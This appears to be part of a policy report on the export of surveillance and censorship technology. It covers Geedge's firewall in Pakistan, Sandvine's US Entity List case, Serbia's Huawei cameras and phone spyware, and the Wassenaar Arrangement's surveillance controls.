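Most of what outsiders know about Geedge comes from a leak. On 11 September 2025 a hacktivist group published 572 gibibytes of files from Geedge and from MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that works closely with the company. About four-fifths of the data is a copy of a Linux software library. The rest includes source code, internal documents and records of engineers' tasks. Amnesty and several partners had studied the files for almost a year before the leak became public.

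The files show how a censorship system can keep changing after a government buys it. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) reports that Geedge updates its core software remotely from China, so foreign customers can "inherit" functions that the company first tested at home. Some of that testing took place in Xinjiang. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* describes a project there, begun in 2022, that maps a person's relationships from their contacts and online groups and alerts officials when a target enters a particular area or changes SIM card. Neither account shows that Pakistani officials have used these functions, but if Geedge includes them in an update, Pakistan could acquire them without a new purchase or any public decision.

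Geedge's employees in China can also manage customers' systems remotely. InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the leak, found that the company shared data about its customers' internet users with students at MESA. A government that buys Geedge's firewall to control its own networks therefore lets a foreign company and a foreign state's laboratory see some of what its citizens do online. This dependence is more serious than Ecuador's on the company that maintained its cameras, because it involves data as well as repairs.

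Geedge's customers also help one another through a shared database of VPN servers and similar services, which the company compiles from detections in all the countries where its systems operate. A server that one government's system detects can appear on other governments' block lists almost immediately. Pakistan could block a service because it was detected in Ethiopia, even if the two governments have never discussed censorship. This is the clearest case in the leak of a practice spreading through a product, and it spreads among the buyers as well as from China.

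Researchers know less about the product's default settings, which could influence an inexperienced operator. When GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak* appeared, nobody had yet carefully studied the source code.

### Who decides what to block

Geedge gives its customers an interface where local staff choose which VPNs and other tools to allow or block. InterSecLab found that customers can have different rules for different regions. Lists of blocked sites are rare in the leak because Geedge treats them as its customers' data.

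Tests of which websites people can reach support the view that customers choose what to block. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues extracted 6.9 million web domains from the leak and tried to connect to them from several countries. They also tested a standard ranking of the world's million most popular domains, and found 19,406 of these blocked in Pakistan and 1,713 in Myanmar, although both governments are Geedge customers. If the product came with a fixed Chinese block list, the two numbers should be much closer.

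The comparison is approximate. The test detects only blocking that ends connections abruptly, and Myanmar may rely more on other kinds. The researchers also did not sort the blocked domains by topic, so it is unclear how much of Pakistan's longer list is pornography and how much is political content.

The leak contains no explicit order from the Chinese state to export the system, but this is weak evidence that Geedge acted independently. An engineering company's task records are unlikely to include such an order, and the files also contain little about prices or contracts. Geedge has links to the state besides MESA. Amnesty's trade data show that a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, where Fang has been chief scientist, shipped servers to Pakistan for the firewall. Another of the corporation's subsidiaries, CEIEC, built Ecuador's camera network. In January 2024 Fang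 said that Geedge aimed to promote "Chinese solutions to the world" and named Belt and Road countries as a priority. This aim fits government policy, but a company seeking customers would say much the same without instructions.

Tong and Cai argue that governments that adopt Geedge's system are "aligning their concept of 'normal' Internet governance with that of Beijing". Pakistan's history does not support this well. In 2018, when the PTA bought from a Canadian company, it already treated central filtering as a normal part of its job. The main laws that Amnesty criticizes for permitting censorship and surveillance also predate Geedge's arrival. In 2024 there were reports that Pakistan would require VPN users to register, which resembles Chinese practice, but Amnesty does not connect the requirement to Geedge.

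Officials have somewhat changed how they justify the system. In 2018 they said the target was immoral content. On 1 December 2026 the information technology minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, told a Senate committee that the firewall and web management system were protecting the country's digital networks, according to Daily Imroz's *IT minister briefs Senate panel on cyber safeguards and connectivity* (2026). China also describes this kind of blocking as a security measure. But many governments use cybersecurity language, and in 2024 the PTA was still citing morality, along with national security and incitement to hatred, as reasons to block content.

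### Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar

In Pakistan, Geedge replaced a Western supplier. Its customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar gained tools they had not had before, but in each country the purchase followed a political change or crisis that had little to do with China.

Kazakhstan was Geedge's first foreign government customer. Global Voices links the deal to the start of Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's presidency in 2019, when he promised a "state that listens" to its citizens. Geedge began work in Ethiopia around 2021, after war broke out in the Tigray region. Researchers say the government used the system to detect and respond to unrest.

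Geedge began work in Myanmar in 2023, two years after the army overthrew the elected government. It helped the junta block 55 apps, including the messaging services Signal and WhatsApp. Tong and Cai found no direct evidence that the junta had used Geedge's technology to target individual activists, though it now has the means to do so. According to the leaked files, Frontiir, an internet provider with Norwegian, Danish and British funding, had Geedge hardware in its data centres. Frontiir denies that it helped with censorship or surveillance.

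### Phone tapping and the Western components

Pakistan has a separate system for tapping phones, the Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS). Telecom companies must install it to operate in the country. An officer who enters a phone number can obtain the user's calls, text messages and location, as well as the names of the websites they visit. Amnesty estimates that the system can monitor more than four million people at once, about 2 per cent of the population. The number of people the agencies actually monitor is unknown.

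The word "lawful" in the product's name refers to a widespread norm that police may tap a phone if they have legal authority. Pakistani law requires a warrant, but Amnesty found from court records that no agency had ever obtained one for information held in LIMS, and that since 2024 intelligence officers above a certain rank have had unlimited access without one. The software came from Germany, where interception needs legal authority, but buying it did not lead Pakistani agencies to follow that requirement. The same thing happened with the American software that Chinese police bought.

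The system became public through a case in the Islamabad High Court. Bushra Bibi, the wife of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, sued after someone leaked her private calls. The defence ministry and intelligence agencies denied that they could tap phones. The PTA then admitted under questioning that it had ordered phone companies to install LIMS for "designated agencies". As with the hidden camera feeds in Quito, the denials suggest that officials did not expect the public to accept the surveillance.

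Companies from four countries besides China and Canada supplied parts of the two systems. The replies that Amnesty, The New Arab, Global Voices and Inkstick report from these companies were mostly brief.

| Company | Product in Pakistan, according to Amnesty | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Niagara Networks (United States) | Hardware that copies traffic from fibre lines, used in both versions of the firewall | It follows American export rules and often does not know its end customers |
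| Thales (France) | Licensing software on Geedge's servers | Geedge's software does not need the product to function |
| Utimaco (Germany) | The interception software in LIMS | It answered questions in October 2024 but did not respond to the findings |
| Datafusion (United Arab Emirates) | Centres where officials search the data from LIMS | It sells only to law enforcement and does not make LIMS |

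Pakistani intermediaries handled many of these purchases, which makes Niagara's answer plausible. It also means that a company can obey export rules without learning that its product is part of a national firewall. Datafusion probably meant its answer to be reassuring, but it is less so because officers use its centres in Pakistan without warrants.

Geedge uses Sentinel, a Thales product, to limit how long customers can use its software. Amnesty says Geedge's machines will not run without Sentinel, while Thales says it contributes nothing to the software's performance or surveillance functions. Both could be partly right if Geedge designed its software to require a Sentinel licence but could remove that requirement.

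Export officials said even less than the companies. The German and Canadian licensing authorities acknowledged Amnesty's letters but did not answer its questions, and the German government refused to tell parliament whether it had licensed exports by Utimaco or Datafusion.

### Sandvine's listing and its promises

Amnesty dates Sandvine's withdrawal from Pakistan to 2023, before the United States put the company on its Entity List of restricted buyers on 27 February 2024. This conflicts with Global Voices' account that Sandvine ended its contract with Pakistan under pressure from American sanctions. Sandvine may have left because it feared being listed, as campaigners had been taking evidence against it to American officials for years, but Global Voices does not document this.

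Sandvine was listed because of Egypt, not Pakistan. According to the rule in the Federal Register (2024), the company supplied Egypt's government with deep packet inspection technology, which the government used to block news and target political figures and human-rights activists. Five months earlier, Citizen Lab (2023), a research group at the University of Toronto, had notified Sandvine that someone had used its devices to deliver spyware to a person in Egypt by tampering with that person's web traffic as it passed between two Egyptian networks. Amnesty later found this function in Geedge's system, but a buyer did not need a Chinese supplier to get it.

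The listing covered Sandvine's offices in six countries, and the Commerce Department said it would normally refuse licences. New investors took over the company that summer and appointed a new board. In a September 2024 statement, Sandvine admitted past misuse of its products and said its response had been insufficient. It promised to stop operating in non-democratic countries and in others where the threat to digital rights was too high. It had already left 32 countries and would leave another 24. Sandvine would end service to government customers in Egypt on 31 March 2025, and to the remaining customers there and in the other countries by the end of that year. The company, now called AppLogic Networks, still publishes the statement.

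Sandvine also promised to donate 1 per cent of its profits to groups that protect internet freedom, to consult civil society, and to have a new ethics committee review business decisions. It used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index to decide which countries were undemocratic. Salespeople cannot easily argue with such a simple rule, but it does not address misuse in countries that meet the standard.

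The United States announced Sandvine's removal from the Entity List on 21 October 2024, less than eight months after adding it. The formal rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024), says only that officials relied on information they had received and on their own review. The bureau's press release, *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), gives the reasons, repeats the company's promises and says the government will monitor them. In it, a senior Commerce official calls the case "a clear example" of how the government can use the list to change companies' behaviour.

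At that point Sandvine still had more than five months to cut off the Egyptian government, whose use of its products had led to the listing. *Proceed with caution* (2024), by the digital rights group Access Now, welcomed the reforms but objected that the US government had acted on "promises made in a press release". The group wanted published criteria for removal and a probation period with regular public reports. It also asked Sandvine to disable the censorship functions of equipment it left behind.

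One reason to remove a company from the list quickly is that other listed companies have less reason to reform if reform brings no relief. But the government could have waited until April 2025, or made removal conditional on the Egyptian exit, without weakening that incentive much.

### What the company has done since

Sandvine kept several of its promises on time. In January 2025 it appointed Carol Tate, formerly chief compliance officer at Intel, to run ethics and compliance, and Michael Breen to advise the board on human rights (Sandvine, 2025). The company became AppLogic Networks that March. It says it left its Egyptian government customers by 31 March 2025 and completed its exit from "over 20 non-democracies" on 31 December, but it has not said whether these include all 24 countries it had promised to leave. AppLogic Networks (2026) also says its human-rights reviews have led it to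 decline some sales.

The company has also changed its products' defaults, or at least now describes them as a safeguard. Its software disguises subscribers' identities unless a customer buys a licence to see them, and customers need separate licences to block or redirect traffic. These defaults could restrain a customer who doesn't buy the extra licences, but the company still sells them.

In February 2026, eleven rights groups and news outlets, including Access Now and the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), asked for evidence on whether Egyptian authorities were still using Sandvine's technology to block websites. Their letter, CPJ's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026), says that Egypt was still blocking at least 630 sites. It cites the news site Zawia3 as an example, but Egypt blocked Zawia3 on 20 February 2025, before Sandvine's deadline for leaving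 its government customers, so the original block does not show that the equipment worked after the exit.

AppLogic replied that neither it nor Sandvine does business in Egypt and that "neither company owns any hardware in that country". It did not say what had happened to the devices in Egypt or whether anyone had disabled them. Equipment sold to an Egyptian customer would belong to the customer, so the reply does not rule out that the devices are still in use. Geedge's reuse of Sandvine hardware in Pakistan shows that such equipment can remain useful after its maker has left.

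According to the letter, AppLogic also cancelled a meeting with Egyptian groups at the last minute, citing vague concerns about staff safety. AppLogic says Access Now cancelled a meeting in October 2025 with one of the groups that signed. The company has made its first donation, which its own rules require to be at least $25,000, to a "global NGO" that it does not name, so the Egyptian groups cannot tell whether any of the money went towards repairing the harm in their country.

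AppLogic Networks' account of its identity also serves its interests. In a January 2026 letter to a business and human-rights organization, the company insisted that it is "entirely distinct" from Sandvine and that the past conduct was Sandvine's alone. In the same letter, it listed among its achievements its support for Sandvine's compliance reports to the American government, including the report on leaving those countries. If the new company takes credit for the withdrawal, it is hard to see why it should have no responsibility for remedying the past conduct.

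### What changes when a supplier leaves

The listing clearly changed Sandvine. The company had sold to almost any kind of government, but it then left 56 countries and began reviewing sales for human-rights risk, and it has kept to most of this for two years. The Canadian company adopted the American government's norm partly because its investors needed it to be able to buy American goods. Listing may not work as well on Geedge, which has customers among China's own provinces and builds much of its system from open-source software that anyone can download.

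Pakistan's experience is less encouraging. Whatever the cause, Sandvine left in 2023, which is the result an export control aims for, but by December a more powerful system was running, partly on Sandvine's own hardware. The departure may not have led to the increase in power, since Pakistan had wanted more than the 2018 system could do and would probably have looked for an upgrade even if Sandvine had stayed.

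Sandvine's experience in Belarus suggests that a supplier has little leverage when it threatens to withdraw support. This weakens the case some people would make for a company with a human-rights policy to stay, though they could also argue that its successor may not care. After the disputed 2020 election, Sandvine (2020) said that the national internet exchange had altered Sandvine's technology to restrict the internet. The company publicly repeated a demand that the exchange return the equipment and stop "choking the internet", which implies that the first demand had failed. By 2024 Sandvine had concluded that contracts and technical measures were not enough.

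Updates and licences give an exporter more control than hardware does, because customers need them repeatedly. If Amnesty is right about Sentinel, Thales could make Geedge's systems harder to keep running by refusing to renew the licences, at least until Geedge found a substitute. Niagara has no such control over the devices that Pakistan already owns and has moved from the old firewall to the new one.

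The effect of a supplier's refusal also depends on its timing. Geedge had only just been founded when Pakistan invited bids for its first system in 2018. If Sandvine had refused then, it might have delayed the firewall by years, unless another established supplier had taken the contract. By 2023, Pakistan could buy a tested product from Geedge, which was looking for customers.

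## Belgrade's Huawei cameras and Serbian data protection law

Serbia, which hopes to join the European Union, bought Chinese police cameras while rewriting its privacy law on the EU model. The new law gave campaigners and a regulator grounds to challenge the cameras, and the government twice withdrew bills that would have let police use them for facial recognition. But the cameras stayed, and in 2026 a source in the interior ministry said the ministry was running facial recognition software from Russia and Japan. The law seems to have done more to stop the government from admitting that it uses facial recognition than to stop it from buying the technology.

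### The agreement with Huawei

The interior ministry signed a memorandum with Huawei and bought the equipment in 2019, according to CEPA, an American think tank. When the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, asked about the purchase, the ministry replied that it was confidential, Biometric Update reported at the time. Researchers learned more from pages on Huawei's website, which described cameras and video-management systems at 60 sites in Belgrade. The pages disappeared after the researchers drew attention to them.

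The number of cameras is still uncertain. In 2019 the plan covered about 800 locations, with software to read faces and number plates. SEE Check's *Facial Recognition Technology Brings Negative Impacts on Civil Liberties and Human Rights* dates the first sighting of a biometric camera in Belgrade to June 2019, and cites police information that there were later more than 1,000 cameras at 600 locations. Many accounts give a figure of 8,000, but they differ on which cameras it includes. Biometric Update once gave it as the number of Huawei cameras planned for the capital, and in *Serbia's surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit* as the number Serbia already had.

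A camera capable of facial recognition may not be using it, since software must also turn each face into a set of measurements and compare them with a database of known people. In 2021 the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Biometrics in Belgrade* found that the police appeared to use the cameras mainly for ordinary video, but could activate the biometric features "with the turn of a switch". The ministry's main defence rested on this distinction. It said it had bought no recognition software and was waiting for a law to regulate the technology.

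### The impact assessment

Serbia's Law on Personal Data Protection, which took effect in August 2019, closely follows the EU's data protection regulation. This is a form of the Brussels effect, though Serbia's wish to join the EU matters more in this case than access to the European market. Article 54 requires an organization to carry out an impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. As under the EU regulation, the assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people affected and set out safeguards. To use facial recognition in the street, the police would have to explain whose faces they would search for, what would happen to data about everyone else, and why less intrusive methods would not work.

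The ministry's first answers suggested that it could not do this. According to GISWatch, a yearly review of digital rights, the ministry told SHARE that the new law did not yet apply. That was correct at the time, but the cameras would still be there when the law took effect. The ministry had also referred to an analysis of crime in Belgrade, but when SHARE asked for a copy, the ministry answered that no document contained this information or the locations of the cameras. The ministry would struggle to show that a camera was necessary on a particular street without a crime analysis, and it could not fully describe the system without a list of locations.

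When the ministry did write an assessment, SHARE and two other Serbian groups, Partners Serbia and the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy (BCSP), faulted its methodology. They concluded that it met neither the formal nor the substantive requirements of the law and called on the ministry to suspend the project. According to SHARE, the data protection commissioner, who is independent of the ministry, then published an opinion that confirmed their findings. The ministry rewrote the assessment twice, and CEPA reports that the commissioner found both new versions inadequate.

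The commissioner, Milan Marinović, also called the decision to deploy the cameras "obviously a political" one and said that Serbian law did not deal adequately with the risks of video surveillance (Biometric Update). According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, his opinion and the public campaign had apparently stalled facial recognition. The cameras still recorded, so the failed assessment at most delayed one function of the system.

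### Two draft laws withdrawn

In 2021 the ministry then sought explicit legal authority by proposing a Law on Internal Affairs to replace the existing police law. The proposal included provisions for capturing and automatically analysing people's biometric data in public places. The public had three weeks to comment. SHARE, which had helped start a campaign called "Thousands of Cameras", asked for a moratorium, and EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, wrote to the government in support of the request (SHARE Foundation).

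The interior minister, Aleksandar Vulin, withdrew the draft on 23 September 2021. EDRi's *Serbia withdraws a proposed Biometric Surveillance Bill following national and international pressure* called this a key victory for SHARE. Vulin called the withdrawal "my personal defeat" and said that President Aleksandar Vučić had asked for it, according to Civic Space Watch. He also promised to keep fighting for a secure Serbia "despite the agents and their financiers", so he had clearly not accepted the campaigners' view of what police should be allowed to do.

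In December 2022 the ministry published a second draft, which described two kinds of search. The first ran automatically in real time and was limited to places or people specified in "security profiles". The second searched recordings, either to identify an unknown person using the ministry's other databases or to trace the movements of someone already identified (SHARE Foundation). Even with these limits, a real-time search for one suspect would have to scan everyone who walked past. Amnesty International's *Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs of Republic of Serbia* (2023) objected that the draft would legalize biometric mass surveillance.

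The government withdrew this draft too, before the end of the month. It had already held two public hearings and extended the consultation at the request of civil society groups, according to EDRi's *Government retracts again on biometric surveillance* (2023). European Western Balkans' *Withdrawal of the Draft Law on Internal Affairs in Serbia* (2022) cites opponents' threats of mass protest as a reason and suggests that a letter from members of the European Parliament may also have played a part. The members had warned the prime minister that such biometric surveillance was unacceptable and prohibited in the EU.

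The letter overstated European law. The EU's AI Act was still a draft in 2022, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation had criticized an earlier version for leaving loopholes for the police. The final act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and suspects in serious crimes. Opponents of Serbia's draft law were therefore asking for a stricter rule than the EU adopted.

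### Reports that the software is running

In June 2026 an anonymous source in the interior ministry said the ministry had bought and installed two facial recognition programs, FindFace from the Russian company NtechLab and NeoFace Watch from Japan's NEC, and that both were operational, according to The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026). FindFace can search live video, send an alert when it finds a match, and map whom a person meets. The ministry and the two companies did not respond to requests for comment.

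The Geopost is based in Kosovo, whose independence Serbia does not recognize, and one unnamed source is weak evidence. But older evidence supports its report. The ministry's procurement plan for 2019 listed an "NEC facial recognition system", although no tender followed. That year Qurium, a technology non-profit, found a FindFace server in Serbia, and in 2020 an NtechLab founder listed Serbia among the countries where the company had clients. This makes the purchases likely. It is weaker evidence that police use the programs routinely, and none of it shows that the programs are connected to Huawei's street cameras.

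If the source is right, the ministry's assurance that it had no recognition software was false or later became false. The failed assessments and withdrawn bills would then have limited what the ministry could say in public. They may still constrain police somewhat, since a court could reject evidence from a search that no law permits. But police do not need admissible evidence to find out who attended a march or to decide whom to call in for questioning.

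The Geopost reports that the new draft police law doesn't mention biometrics because of the earlier public outcry. This avoids another fight over legalization, but it also means the draft has no rules on who may search for a face, for what reason, or how long police may keep the result. Campaigners had good reason to oppose the 2022 draft, which would have made mass scanning lawful, but the outcome is still awkward for them if police have the software and no specific law restricts its use.

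Facial recognition has also spread well beyond the police. In 2024 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) found that public bodies had bought biometric surveillance systems for dozens of schools, kindergartens, student dormitories and markets, and for the National Library, according to NUNS, a journalists' association. A kindergarten may not have asked for facial recognition and may never use it, but purchases on this scale make the capability ordinary before any law has approved it.

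### Phones and the protests since 2024

In November 2024 a concrete canopy collapsed at the railway station in Novi Sad, killing 16 people. Hundreds of thousands of Serbians then joined protests demanding accountability and early elections. *Digital Rights Violations Annual Report* (Uzelac, 2025) counted 195 violations of digital rights between September 2024 and August 2025, more than 60 per cent of them connected to the student-led protests. Digital rights violations include much more than police surveillance, so the total does not measure how many protesters the state watched.

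The strongest evidence of surveillance concerns phones rather than street cameras. Some people at earlier protests received fines by post and said police had never checked their identity there. Facial recognition could explain that, but so could an officer who knew them or a photograph on social media. Investigators have been able to say much more about phone surveillance because an intrusion can leave physical traces on the device.

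Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) found that Serbia's police and its domestic intelligence service, the Security Information Agency (BIA), had used tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite against activists and journalists. These tools unlock a phone and copy its contents, and police in many countries use them in criminal investigations. In at least two cases, one of a journalist and the other of a youth activist, someone unlocked the phone with Cellebrite's equipment and then infected it with NoviSpy, Serbian-made spyware that could keep monitoring the phone's owner.

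Amnesty International (2026) describes "informational interviews" at which police officers forcibly unlocked activists' phones. It also found that police had used Cellebrite's tools on the phone of a student protester held at a police station, and that someone had targeted journalists with NSO Group's Pegasus spyware.

Norway had donated Cellebrite equipment to Serbia's interior ministry, according to Amnesty International. Norway is not an EU member but applies the EU's strong data protection regulation, and Serbia has a similar law. Serbian authorities still used such equipment unlawfully against critics, Amnesty reports. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that countries adopt a supplier's political habits along with its equipment.

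The law had embarrassed the ministry over its cameras, but it has done little for the owners of these phones. Prosecutors registered a criminal case in February 2025, and the complaint now covers seven people, but by May 2026 the police had interviewed only two of them. In December 2025 the data protection commissioner's office reported that "no unauthorised or unlawful processing of personal data has taken place" and decided not to inspect the police or BIA further. It said that some law enforcement units did not have forensic tools, which may be true but does not clear the units that had them.

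The same office had rejected the ministry's camera assessments, but that only required comparing a document with the statute. Investigating the phones properly would have meant challenging the security services over secret operations during a political crisis. Amnesty blames "state capture", meaning that those in power control the institutions that are supposed to check them. Serbia had adopted European rules without building institutions strong enough to enforce them against its security services.

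### Brussels, Washington and Beijing

The United States tried to limit Huawei's role in Serbia as well. In September 2020 President Vučić signed an agreement in Washington in which Serbia promised to ban 5G mobile network equipment from untrusted suppliers. The promise did not apply to police cameras. Huawei opened an innovation centre in Belgrade soon after the signing, according to Manojlović's *Srbija i Huawei*, and in December it signed a contract to use the state data centre, where IBM was already a customer.

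It may have had more effect later. Martinović, in *Američki kredit i evropska oprema*, reports that the state telecoms operator has so far used European equipment for its 5G network, and the headline mentions American credit. Serbia can therefore move away from Huawei in 5G while it continues to install the company's cameras. Its government seems to look to different foreign powers for different things, and has not had to choose between them.

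European money and products have also supported Serbian surveillance. According to The Geopost, the interior ministry bought Griffeye, a Swedish forensic program that offers facial recognition, although the commissioner had objected to the plan. Bulgaria, an EU member, licensed exports of surveillance equipment to Serbia, according to Human Rights Watch research cited in Krstić's *'Veoma zabrinjavajuće'*. Serbian police also used EU funds for biometric technology from Papilon, a Russian company under sanctions. The European Commission has said it may recover money spent in breach of its rules (The Geopost), but this would penalize the choice of supplier rather than the use of biometrics.

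The EU has more influence over what Serbia writes into law. Serbia must adopt an AI law by the end of 2026 to receive money from the EU's growth plan for the Western Balkans. In October it still had only a working version, not an official draft, according to Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri*. Ana Toskić Cvetinović of Partners Serbia told the magazine that the text looks almost copied from the EU's AI Act but leaves out some of the protections Serbia needs most. The working version exempts defence, and it would have the government appoint the director of the new supervisory agency and approve its budget. The government is also amending the data protection law, and the draft would restrict people's rights when an organization processes their data for AI.

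## The Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on surveillance technology

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary body of 42 states that keeps a common list of military and dual-use items. Most exporting countries have agreed through the Arrangement to license five kinds of surveillance equipment, including phone-unlocking tools like those Serbian police used against journalists. The list has made it normal for governments to require a licence before a company can sell spyware or equipment that searches a whole country's internet traffic. It has done much less to establish when a government should refuse the licence, and it leaves out most facial recognition cameras.

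### One list and 42 licensing systems

The arrangement began work in 1996, with Russia among its founding members. It replaced a Cold War committee that Western allies had used to keep sensitive goods from the Soviet bloc. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, members take all decisions by consensus and keep their discussions confidential. Each member applies the arrangement's control list through its own law and decides alone which sales to allow.

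Members notify one another when they refuse certain sales to non-members, preferably within 30 days for some items. But under the founding text (Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996), one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse a similar sale, so a customer turned down by France can still try to buy from Italy.

China, Israel, Iran and North Korea are outside the arrangement, according to the Arms Control Association. Of these, China and Israel matter most for surveillance. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identified 188 companies in 31 countries that make spyware and other tools for covertly collecting communications data. Israel had 21 of them and China 10. The Chinese figure is probably too low, because the study relied on public sources, which are scarcer for China than for Europe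 and North America.

The arrangement's stated aims are to prevent destabilizing build-ups of weapons and to keep weapons and dual-use goods from terrorists. It advises members to consider human rights when they export conventional weapons. But Bromley and Brockmann (2026) point out in *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* that it gives no such advice for dual-use items, the part of the list that contains the surveillance tools.

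### Five entries after the Arab Spring

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, reports emerged that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to Arab governments accused of serious abuses. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*, describe two cases. Libyan security agents spied on journalists' communications with equipment from the French company Amesys, and Bahrain's authorities probably used technology from the German company Trovicor to intercept activists' messages. France and Germany both belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so adding such products to its control list was quicker than negotiating a treaty.

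Members added five entries between 2012 and 2019:

| Year | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.A.1.f | Equipment that intercepts or jams mobile phones, including "IMSI catchers", which imitate a phone mast |
| 2013 | 4.A.5 | Systems that create, control or deliver "intrusion software", including some spyware |
| 2013 | 5.A.1.j | Systems that search internet traffic on large networks and map people's contacts |
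| 2019 | 5.D.1.e | Software with which police and intelligence agencies analyse data supplied by telecoms companies |
| 2019 | 5.A.4.b | Forensic tools that get past a device's access controls and extract its raw data |

The campaign group Privacy International welcomed the 2013 additions as recognizing "for the first time" that spying tools needed export controls, according to Statewatch's *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology*. The Arrangement had in fact added an entry on mobile interception the year before, but the 2013 additions went much further.

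All five are an odd fit for the list, which is supposed to cover items that matter to military capabilities and also have civilian uses. Bromley and Maletta call these surveillance products "single-use", since their makers design them only for police and intelligence agencies. Adding them extended a list meant to limit military threats between states to tools that governments often use against their own citizens. The official reasons for the controls did not change to reflect this. The United States controls the 2013 items on grounds of national security and anti-terrorism, according to Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2022), although since October 2020 its officials have also considered human rights when reviewing licences for such items.

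### Why security researchers opposed the American draft

On 20 May 2015, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed a rule to put the 2013 additions into American law. The bureau received almost 300 comments, and most of the objections concerned intrusion software.

The arrangement defines intrusion software as software designed to evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, in order to extract or change data or take control of the device. The entries restrict the systems that create, control or deliver this software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. The drafters had spyware companies in mind, but security researchers do much of the same work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes a short attack to prove the flaw is real, then explains it to the company that has to fix it. If the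 company is abroad, the explanation could count as an export of knowledge for developing intrusion software. While the researcher waited weeks for a licence, anyone else who found the flaw could exploit it.

Companies that test clients' networks by simulating attacks had a similar problem, because their tools also break into networks. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), commenters argued that the entries covered more than intended, would require licences for ordinary business, and could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

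American officials went back to the arrangement because softening only their own rule would have left researchers in other member states facing the original wording. In December 2017 the arrangement published three main changes. The phrase "command and control" replaced broader wording about operating intrusion software or communicating with it. The controls on technical knowledge no longer applied when people exchanged it to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The changes also excluded ordinary software updates. Tools for simulated attacks received no explicit exemption, and Bromley and Maletta report signs that some governments use the entry to control the most advanced of them.

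The final American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after members had agreed the entries. It includes an exception that lets companies export to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover the most heavily sanctioned countries, or government customers in a longer list of countries of concern. Israel is on the longer list, but the exception still covers some work on cyber incidents for its government. The exception also does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will use the product on a system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

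That last condition rules out most sales of spyware, because police want it for phones whose owners have not agreed to it. It restricts sales of network surveillance systems less, because the telecoms company that operates the network may have given permission. The bureau made these systems eligible for the exception even though that part of its draft had attracted far fewer comments.

### Applying the network surveillance entry

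Entry 5.A.1.j is the most relevant to national firewalls. A product needs a licence under this entry only if it meets all of the entry's conditions. All but the last two concern what the product does on a "carrier class" network, such as a country's main internet backbone. The last two require that the product be specially designed to search by "hard selectors", meaning details tied to a person, such as a name, email address or phone number, and to map the relationships of a person or group.

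The entry also excludes products specially designed for marketing or for managing a network's quality of service. The first product in the table below is a national system that inspects internet traffic and blocks some of it. The second is a police camera network that compares passing faces with a watch list.

| Condition | Traffic-inspection system | Cameras with face matching |
|---|---|---|
| Works on a carrier-class internet network | Yes | No. Its video may cross such a network, but it does not monitor the network's traffic |
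| Analyses traffic at the level of applications | Yes, to recognize websites and apps | No |
| Extracts metadata and content, such as messages | Only if it copies content as well as blocking it | No. It extracts faces from its own video |
| Indexes what it extracts | Only if it keeps a searchable store | It may index faces, but not network data |
| Specially designed to search by hard selectors | Depends on the product | Possibly, if officers can search by name |
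| Specially designed to map relationships | Usually needs extra analysis software | Possibly, if it records who meets whom |

This entry therefore does not cover a basic national filter, even one that can censor a whole country. Such a filter recognizes a forbidden site and ends the connection, without storing messages or working out who knows whom. If its maker adds a searchable archive of messages and lets officers look people up by phone number, the filter meets five of the six conditions and still needs no licence under this entry. It meets all six only if the maker also designs it to map relationships.

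A company could avoid the entry by selling the traffic inspection as one product and leaving the relationship mapping to another firm's software. A licensing officer might treat the two as a single system, but only if the officer knew about both sales. The exclusion for service quality creates a similar difficulty, because a machine that prioritizes urgent data can also slow down a messaging app during a protest.

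A product outside this entry may still need an export licence. Another entry may cover it, such as the older ones on encryption. According to EU guidance quoted by Bromley and Maletta, the 2012 entry on mobile interception covers some equipment specially designed for deep packet inspection. Some governments also have catch-all controls, including an EU rule for unlisted surveillance items. But Bromley and Maletta cite reports, one of them about Myanmar, of companies supplying forensic tools that needed no licence because they did not meet the list's technical description.

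The camera network is not covered for a different reason: the entry is about people's communications, and the cameras watch their faces. Some face-matching products map whom a person meets, as the Russian program FindFace reportedly can. Such a product might do everything in the last two rows of the table and still fall outside the entry.

The other four entries do not cover face matching either. Parts of a camera network may need a licence for another reason, such as strong encryption, but that requirement is unrelated to how the police plan to use the faces. The European Parliament and campaign groups have called for controls on some tools of open surveillance, a category that includes facial recognition in Bromley and Maletta's definition. They write that most governments have resisted for fear of disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity products. That fear is reasonable after the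 2015 dispute, but it is a weak reason to leave out street cameras, which have little to do with cybersecurity.

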